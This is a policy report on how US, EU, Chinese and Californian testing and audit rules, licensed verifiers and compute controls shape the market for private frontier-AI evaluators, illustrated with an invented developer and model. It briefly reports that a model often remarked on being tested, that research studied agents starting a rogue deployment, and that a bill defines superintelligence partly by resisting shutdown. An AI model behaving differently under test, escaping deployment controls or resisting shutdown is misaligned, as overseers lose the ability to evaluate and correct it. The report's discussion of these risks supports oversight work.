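Some members of Congress want government testing to be open and binding. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them and give the department the information it requested, including code and training data. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Representative Pramila Jayapal's AI charter and a Senate draft reported in September 2026 would also give the government power to test or block models.

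A bill of this kind could displace more private work than the June order because it would make government testing compulsory. Larch might drop a voluntary outside test if the compulsory one covered the same dangers. But the Hawley-Blumenthal bill also provides for third-party assessments where feasible, so the department could hire private evaluators. A new federal programme would have few testers of its own, and CAISI's trouble in keeping a director suggests that recruiting them would be slow. The programme might therefore depend on private firms for its first few years, though it could later replace them.

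If the department became the main customer for frontier evaluations, it could decide what evaluators tested and whether they could publish. METR itself chose to study whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, but a government contractor might never have been assigned that question.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted a different plan, the Great American AI Act. CAISI would license private bodies to audit developers, and the government would supervise these auditors and leave much of the testing to them.

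### China's official review

China already runs a system of this kind. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules don't apply to systems used only inside a company.

The company first tests its model or hires an outside firm to do it. Technical requirements from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, show what the test involves. The company needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions. When the model was tested on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer.

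The company then sends its report to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own tests and passes the application to the national office. Staff at Chinese AI companies told the Financial Times in 2024 that officials came to their offices to question the models. One company failed without a clear explanation. It asked its competitors what the regulator wanted and passed on the second attempt after several months. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services.

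Private consultancies have found work in this system writing question banks, running practice tests and preparing filings. This is close to absorption, because they test what the regulator will test, and companies have little reason to pay for anything stricter. The official questions deal mainly with banned political content, discrimination and privacy, so the filing rule brings no customers to a firm that tests whether a model can help make a weapon. State-linked institutes do much of the remaining work. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, runs its own AI safety tests.

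The comparison with the West has limits. China had few independent AI evaluators before 2023 for the rule to displace, and its government would probably have restricted private scrutiny of politically sensitive systems anyway. But the Chinese case does show that when the state reviews every public launch, private testers can end up testing only what is on the official question list.

### Who appears in the system cards

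A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. If government testing were already pushing private evaluators out, they should be appearing less often in these reports. The table below lists the main outside testers named in three system cards and in Google's launch post for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Government testers | Private testers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | AISI, CAISI's predecessor | Apollo Research, Eleos AI |
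| GPT-5 (August 2025) | AISI, CAISI | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, SecureBio |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | AISI | Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | Apollo Research, Andon Labs |

Private testers appear alongside government ones in all four cases, and Apollo appears in each. The private testers did different jobs. Eleos studied whether the model might have interests of its own, which neither government institute examined. Pattern Labs tested hacking skills, which both institutes also examine.

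Transformer found that two cards from mid-2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. AISI, the better-funded of the two government testers, was therefore more visible, but we can't tell from that alone whether it took work from private auditors.

A count this small can't show cause. Developers decide whom to invite and whom to name, and they may leave out an evaluator whose contract requires confidentiality. Being named also doesn't show how much access a tester had. Apollo found that Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that a formal assessment would have needed much more work, but the table lists Apollo the same way as a tester that completed a full evaluation.

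## Do laws that require or recognise outside audits protect private auditors?

Apollo tested those four models because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invited it, and each company could choose someone else next time. A law can make auditors less dependent on invitations, either by requiring developers to buy an audit or by rewarding those that do. But such a law usually also decides who may audit, so today's evaluators may not get the work.

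### Where the idea of licensed private regulators comes from

The best-known version of this idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one.

The updated version of *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments don't know enough about AI to write detailed technical rules. Industry standards bodies know more, but voters can't hold them to account for decisions about how much risk is acceptable. Under the paper's plan, the government would decide what result it wants, and private firms would work out how to achieve it and how to test for it.

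Their main example is biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license firms whose methods give high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make toxins, and would refine the requirements as it learned more. Larch could pick any licensed firm and later switch to a cheaper or faster one. The firms wouldn't compete on how much safety they deliver, because each would have to meet the government's target to keep its licence.

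This would protect private auditors from exit, since no developer could do without them. They would also keep writing their own tests, which limits absorption. But the plan relies on the government being able to measure results. It can count accidents involving self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, but it can't measure the risk of a biological attack that way if none has happened. For the rarest dangers, officials would have to judge auditors' methods, and auditors might all adopt the methods officials preferred.

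In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) compares her proposal with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers under government supervision. She acknowledges that although the 1938 law behind this system allowed for more than one such body, FINRA now has a monopoly over brokers, and some scholars think it has come to behave like a government agency. She wants rules that make it easy for companies to change regulators, and she and Clark also suggest limiting the share of the market that one regulator can serve. If a bad regulator had no competitors, the government could hardly revoke its licence, because its clients would have nowhere else to go.

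Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that opt in. A certified developer would get a safe harbour from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse its models, but could still face claims under other laws, such as those on civil rights. Certifiers would examine the whole company, partly because developers change their models almost weekly.

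Demand for Ball's certificate would depend on how much developers expect to lose in lawsuits. Suppose Larch sees a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit because someone misused Heron. The protection is then worth about $10 million a year, and Larch would pay $4 million for certification. If its lawyers put the chance at 0.1%, the protection is worth only $1 million and Larch would not seek certification. American courts have decided too few such cases for anyone to know which estimate is closer.

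### What the laws and bills require

Most actual rules only partly resemble one of these two plans. The table also includes two older audit laws from outside frontier AI, because they have already produced results.

| Rule | Who has to be audited | Who may audit | Who sets the standard | What the audit earns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody, as the scheme is voluntary | Verifiers that meet state requirements | The state, for verifiers | An independent assessment to show buyers | Signed September 2026 |
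| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the riskiest models, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Experts who drafted the code for the European Commission | Help in showing compliance with the AI Act | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large frontier developers | Competent outsiders without financial ties | The developer, above a federal minimum | Compliance with the law | Bill in Congress |
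| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | Very large frontier developers | Licensed verifiers | The Commerce Department, with methods from each verifier | Compliance with the law | Bill in Congress |
| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Outside auditors | Nobody, in law | Reputation | Signed September 2026 |
| New York City hiring law | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Independent auditors, with no licence | The city | Permission to use the tool, whatever the result | Enforced since July 2023 |
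| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines | Independent auditors with proven expertise | EU law | Compliance with the law | First reports in 2024 |

California's SB 813 began as something close to Ball's plan. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by AI certified by a private body that the state's attorney general had designated, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). By January 2026 the bill had changed to include a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), which names Fathom as the bill's source.

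The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee the framework from 1 January 2027, and verifiers will have to meet requirements for expertise. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of evaluators. Its author and McNerney had agreed to amend their bills to work together, according to his office's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

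A voluntary scheme doesn't directly give auditors customers. It could help a small, little-known firm, though, because a hospital could check that the firm meets the state's requirements before trusting its report on Heron. Accreditation provides much the same service in Britain.

The European code of practice comes closer to requiring audits. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. But they can go without an outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call, and couldn't appoint one. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, as a shortage of certifiers threatened to do for medical devices. It also lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it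 decides that none of the applicants is good enough.

The White House accord is the weakest of these arrangements. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes its measures as largely voluntary, so a company that signed it can stop using an outside auditor without breaking any law.

### How the FRONTIER Act would treat auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as a revision of their earlier proposal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought it was an improvement but still needed major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

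The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of work, one of which is auditing "large" frontier developers. These are developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Each year, they would have to hire an outsider to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence, and its fee couldn't depend on what it finds.

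A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and report at least every six months. Under the bill, "good enough" means that the safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No accepted method exists for that calculation. Each applicant for a verifier's licence would propose its own methods, and a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would decide whether every part of its plan was adequate.

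A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to look hard for problems. It may also encourage them to report every problem they can imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

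The rule on timing is better designed than Europe's was for medical devices. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the under secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, so developers would not have to hire a verifier before one was available. But a single licensed firm is enough to start the one-year period. If its rivals took more than a year to qualify, it could sign up every very large developer before they were licensed.

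Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The price of liability insurance was a complaint among the small audit firms that stopped auditing public companies after Enron. The immunity should keep that cost down for licensed verifiers, but the unlicensed auditors who do the annual checks wouldn't get it. It also removes one reason for verifiers to be careful, so the government's willingness to revoke licences would matter even more.

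Licensed verifiers would also have a legal right to see unredacted records and question staff, which most evaluators lack today. The developer would have to publish a summary of each assessment and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Buyers could then compare the findings on Heron with those on a rival model, so the assessments could remain informative even though every very large developer had to have one. How much buyers would learn depends on the redactions, which may cover trade secrets, cybersecurity and several other subjects.

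Fathom praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers without fixing one testing method in law. An endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases similarly argues that independent verifiers can adapt in ways static rules can't. The bill leaves testing methods open, but it contains little to keep verifiers competing. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. Congress would learn of a monopoly from these reports but would have to pass another law to break it up.

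### What earlier audit laws produced

New York City's hiring law shows how little work an audit requirement can create for auditors. Employers that use automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the law doesn't require any particular result.

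*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The study couldn't determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that expects bad audit results can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

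The city did little to challenge these decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Auditors gain little from an audit requirement if employers don't expect anyone to enforce it.

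Small firms did some of the audits. They included specialists such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, and consultancies that already analysed employment statistics, such as DCI Consulting and BLDS. They could enter the market easily because the city required no licence and the calculations are fairly simple. But demand was limited even among employers that complied, because the city's rules sometimes let several employers rely on one audit of the same tool.

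The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission publishes the list of companies covered, so none can quietly decide that it is exempt. When the first reports appeared in late 2024, well-known accounting and consulting firms had won most of the prominent clients. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a much smaller firm, audited Wikipedia.

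Several auditors reported failures to comply, so these audits weren't a formality. But many of the law's terms have no agreed technical meaning, and in some audits the auditor applied definitions supplied by the platform. An experienced evaluator might have challenged those definitions more readily than a firm new to the subject.

A frontier AI mandate would probably work more like the European law. A government can easily list the few companies that spend billions of dollars on AI, and a skipped audit would be obvious. Auditors could therefore expect these companies to commission the audits, but the clients would be large multinationals that already know the big accounting firms.

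### Six developers and five auditors

A well-enforced mandate can still leave auditors short of work. Suppose a law covers six developers, and each needs two $2 million audits a year. Total spending is $24 million a year. If the government licenses five auditors and they share the work equally, each receives $4.8 million a year before paying for its licence.

They can't share it equally, because a developer will normally use the same auditor for both audits. Suppose a licensed auditor spends $2 million a year on its licence, secure offices and permanent staff, and another $1.2 million on each audit.

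| Clients | Audits a year | Revenue | Costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | $4 million | $4.4 million | −$0.4 million |
| Two | 4 | $8 million | $6.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Three | 6 | $12 million | $9.2 million | $2.8 million |

An auditor needs two clients to make a profit, so six developers can support at most three auditors. If all five auditors find a client, four will have only one and lose money. They might carry on for a year or two hoping to win another, but some would eventually leave. If one auditor signs up three developers, the other three developers can keep only one more auditor profitable.

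The figures are invented, but any market with so few customers has this problem, which also makes it harder for auditors to be independent. An auditor with two clients goes from a profit of $1.2 million to a loss of $0.4 million if one of them leaves, so it will hesitate to write a report that Larch won't like. Whether auditors do better work when somebody else chooses and pays them is a separate question.

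All five auditors could survive if the price rose to $2.4 million an audit, because one client would then slightly more than cover an auditor's costs. Developers that spend billions on AI could afford this, but auditors would be tempted to undercut one another. The government could also limit each auditor to two clients, in line with Hadfield and Clark's suggestion, but unless prices rose, that would preserve at most three auditors in this example.

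Some of the FRONTIER Act's provisions would make the market larger than the example suggests. Large developers below the top tier would need annual audits too, and auditors could sell to hospitals and banks. Other provisions would raise auditors' costs. The under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, and a verifier would have only seven days to judge a developer's plan for fixing the problems the verifier had found. To meet such deadlines, an auditing firm has to keep staff available who may have nothing to do for weeks.

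### Who could afford to enter?

Large accounting firms could easily bear a loss of $0.4 million a year while they waited for more clients. But the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and these firms might find that difficult. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT to businesses, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 employees. The under secretary would have to decide whether such deals disqualify a firm only from auditing that developer or from holding a licence at all. The stricter rule would leave more of the market to specialists, though some of them also sell services to developers.

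METR has enough money to enter. Donors promised it $71 million over six months, almost three times the yearly value of the whole audit market in the example. But METR takes no funding from AI companies, and under the bill the developer hires the verifier. To become a verifier, METR would have to change its policy, work without a fee or find another way to be paid. If it stayed outside the system, it could continue its voluntary work, but developers might be less willing to give it staff time and access once they also had to deal with a compulsory verifier.

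Hadfield and Clark expected licensing to push non-profit evaluators either to raise much more from donors or to become companies and seek investors. Both changes have already begun without a federal mandate. METR has new funding commitments, and Apollo has converted to a for-profit company. Apollo's investors presumably hope for a much larger market than six developers can provide.

Smaller firms could enter as subcontractors. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier pass specialised parts of an assessment to another organisation, so a team of ten that is very good at testing for cyberattack skills could take part without running a whole assessment. The team would still have to meet the rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality for the work it did. The verifier would remain responsible for the report, so it would probably decide what the subcontractor tested and how its findings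 appeared. A small firm might survive this way but lose its direct relationship with developers and the public.

### One national licence or many state ones?

Software companies object to state-specific audit regimes because a developer might have to prove the same thing to different officials in different formats. Separate state licences could create a similar problem for auditors. If three states each required their own licence, each costing $400,000 a year, the auditor with two clients in the example would lose its entire $1.2 million profit. A large firm could spread these costs over many clients, so separate licences would favour it over a specialist.

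Supporters reply that the alternative to state rules may be no rules. McNerney said California had to take the lead on assessing AI risks because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so. His law, SB 813, is also voluntary, so it doesn't force a developer to repeat an audit. This is a good defence of the law, but it wouldn't apply if several states each required an audit from a locally licensed firm. Those states could reduce the burden by accepting one another's licences.

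The FRONTIER Act would override state laws in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, a provision aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still set rules for their own purchases of AI, so a state hospital could go on asking for a private certificate. SB 813 might survive, since it doesn't require developers to do anything.

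Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors would gain a new kind of work, and states could add more, but the cost of separate state licences might return.

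Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP found no agreement among lawmakers on whether federal rules should override state ones. A small auditor that wants to prepare for a licence therefore has to start spending before it knows which governments will require one, while a large accounting firm can afford to wait.

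## What would compute rules do to the demand for private audits?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's revenue and spending would determine whether it needs an audit. A compute rule depends instead on the chips a company buys or rents, or on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Officials can count chips and calculations, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. A government might therefore rely on the count and stop asking for tests of the model's behaviour. Someone would still have to check the count, which could create new work for auditors.

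| Rule | What someone has to verify | Who does the checking | Does a private auditor's evidence count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that triggers duties | The total computation used to train a model | The developer reports it, and a regulator can challenge the figure | It can support the figure, and may help to meet the duties that follow |
| Export licence for chips | A chip's performance, its buyer and its use | The exporter and the US Commerce Department | Yes for one group of chips, which an outside laboratory must test |
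| Customer and location checks | Who rents computing power and where the chips are | Chip sellers, data centres and chip makers | It may help a company show that it took care, but the company stays responsible |
| Cap or permit for training runs | That no run exceeds the limit | Nobody yet, as neither the US nor the EU has such a rule | It would depend on the law |

### The arithmetic of a threshold

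Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose Heron has 1 trillion parameters and Larch trains it on 17 trillion tokens:

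6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations

That is just above 10²⁶, the threshold that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those, so a model's advertised size can overstate its training compute. If Heron used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, barely over the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

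Training methods also improve. Suppose that each year developers need a third as much computation as the year before to build a model as capable as Heron.

| | Operations needed to match Heron | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| After one year | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| After two years | 1.13 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| After three years | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

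The actual pace may be faster. In 2025 Ball estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving by about 400% a year, which would cut the compute requirement to a third in less than ten months.

If a law required an outside evaluation of every model above 10²⁶ operations, Larch would have to buy one for Heron. If five rivals matched Heron a year later with 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations each, none of them would have to buy one. Six models could then help someone break into a hospital's computers, but only Larch would be required to hire an auditor.

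The number of models above the compute threshold could still rise, because developers often use efficiency gains to train bigger models. Ball is more worried about this. He argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover far more models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Auditors might gain clients overall while doing less and less work for the most efficient developers, whose models could be just as risky.

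### Can a threshold be repaired?

Ball also objects that many existing thresholds would have missed reasoning models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. These models work through a problem before answering, and they get much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He adds that if future models learn continuously, there may be no finished model to measure. He would regulate the companies instead.

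Lawmakers have partly answered the first objection. SB 53 counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid its threshold by moving work to a later stage. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model poses none.

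Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter, to be followed by closer tests that determine what precautions a model needs. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, and an outsider can check the figure fairly cheaply. A threshold used this way brings evaluators clients and doesn't replace them. But it has to be too broad at first, and as the table shows, a fixed threshold gradually becomes too narrow. Someone would have to keep lowering it or designate models one by one, and a regulator needs behavioural tests to know which models to designate.

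Regulating companies by their size avoids some of this. A developer that spends billions of dollars stays covered however efficient it becomes. But the five rivals that matched Heron may be small enough that a spending test would miss them too. A law that covered any developer meeting either test would give auditors the most clients. SB 53, by contrast, applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed the computation threshold and also have more than $500 million in revenue.

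### Export licences and a laboratory test

American export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, now send work to private testers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a third party in the United States must test the chip's performance before export.

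It doesn't send any to METR or Apollo, though. The laboratory confirms how fast a chip calculates but doesn't assess what a customer might train on it. Exporters make several of the other certifications themselves, including one that American buyers have enough supply.

The testing work has also been unreliable, and a laboratory that hired staff to test two million chips would have had very little to do. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, and shipments to China couldn't exceed half the amount sold to American customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none of those had shipped. In July a senior official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says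 Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), and Nvidia later stopped the sales.

Stricter controls could remove even that work. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would block sales to China of chips a generation more advanced than the H200. Enforcing a ban takes customs officers and investigators but few laboratories, since there are no shipments to approve.

### Who is renting the chips?

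A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could apparently still rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule meant to stop this. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

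A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already exceeded it have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

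The seller has to collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

A data centre might pay an outside auditor to trace its customers' owners, and a nervous seller might insist on it. The report would be evidence of care, but the seller would still be legally responsible. A clean report might not help much if the seller had other reasons for suspicion.

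The Bureau has also become less willing to accept private assurances elsewhere in the supply chain. Some chip factories and packaging firms can attest to a finished chip's characteristics to help show that it isn't restricted. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the new rule narrows this option when the chip's designer has links to China or certain other countries.

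Most of this checking has little to do with frontier training. Training Heron on 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take almost 11 years. The rule can therefore require ownership checks at a data centre too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. The rule also doesn't cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States. A 2024 proposal, which National Law Review summarises, would make American cloud companies verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

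Building an audit business on the November rule would be risky. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Bureau has the legal power to impose all of it. The Bureau had previously advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its authority that hasn't become law.

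Such work can disappear quickly. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes the November rule's predecessor, a January 2025 rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters might have paid for help counting those operations, but the government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repealed it.

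### Where are the chips?

The Chip Security Act targets chip smuggling. The version introduced in May 2025, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. The bill would also require chip makers to share credible information about chips that end up with forbidden users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

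By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). It also included the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put all three in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

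One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a server in a known place and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore isn't in Beijing, but not what the chip is calculating.

Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in late November, Nvidia announced that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI chips) would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The government would do the audit with Nvidia's tool, so a private firm would have to find a narrower job. It could try to fool the software, for example, since Nvidia profits from selling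 chips and isn't the best judge of its own tracking. That job would require experts in hardware security, and few of the people who now test how models behave would qualify.

### Would a cap make behavioural tests unnecessary?

A cap on training is the simplest case in which compute rules could replace evaluators. If developers may not train models above a certain size, nobody needs to pay to evaluate such models. Chip makers, cloud companies and customs officers could enforce the limit without testing any models.

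The argument is right about models that never get built. In the earlier example, six developers each bought two $2 million audits a year, which could support three auditors. If a cap halved the number of new models, and each developer needed only one audit a year, total spending would fall from $24 million to $12 million. With the same costs, an auditor would need three clients to make a profit, so only two could survive.

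Models trained under a fixed cap on computation can still become more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year, then after two years a run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ today. To hold capability at its current level, the government would have to cut a cap of 10²⁶ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ within three years, well below the present European threshold. It would need behavioural tests to know how far to cut. Developers can also improve an existing model without another large training run, by giving it better tools or more computing time per answer. A cap therefore reduces the number of models to test, but the remaining models still need testing.

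Private evaluators could still lose business if a government that had just imposed a compute cap believed it didn't need to require audits as well.

Ball wrote in 2025 that limiting computing power in the domestic economy would be senseless, but some members of Congress now want to go almost that far. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in September that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill would also bar the release of superintelligence, defined partly by abilities such as breaking into secured systems or continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down.

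Applying that definition would require evaluators, because nobody can tell from a chip count whether a model resists being shut down. A permanent ban defined by behaviour could therefore create more work for private testers than a cap defined by computing operations, although they would have few new models to examine during the pause.

### Checking a training run

Larch's figure is simple to check against the company's chip use. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, training Heron would take about 72 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for about four months. An auditor can compare this estimate with cloud invoices, electricity bills and training software logs. If the records show 100 million chip-hours, Larch has to explain the other 28 million.

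An accounting firm could learn to do most of this. But the method fails if Larch has falsified the logs or has a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch that kind of cheating. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run for an inspector to repeat parts of it and check the results against those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. Shavit intended this both for national rules and for agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

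Later work is still some way from producing a service that an auditor could sell. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers, but found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or properly tested.

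Ball objects to putting any more controls into hardware. He says a chip that examines its user's computations would contain a government-mandated security weakness, and at worst would let officials spy on everything run on it. He expects some users to move to unmonitored machines and foreign rivals to build their own chips. He also argues that controls tend to spread. The American export rules began with a narrow range of products and within about two years had grown into a plan to regulate large data centres worldwide.

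Defenders of compute rules reply that chips are still easier to govern than software. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies. Ball calls their case well articulated. His privacy objection is convincing for chips that inspect what people compute, but it has little force against a location check or an audit of invoices. His point about unmonitored machines will become more important if training gets cheaper, though in 2025 he could point only to "modestly sophisticated models" trained on scattered hardware.

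Ball does support one compute rule, which would relax permitting for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. This could suit private auditors. Somebody would have to inspect each site, and an auditor who already checks who can copy Heron's weights would find much of the work familiar.

Compute rules could therefore increase demand for private audits without helping the people who now test frontier models. To use invented figures, if 200 foreign data centres each paid $100,000 a year to have their customers checked, the total would be $20 million, not far below the $24 million for frontier audits in the earlier example. Most of that $20 million would go to accountants, investigators and security firms.

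## Do private auditors do better work than government testers?

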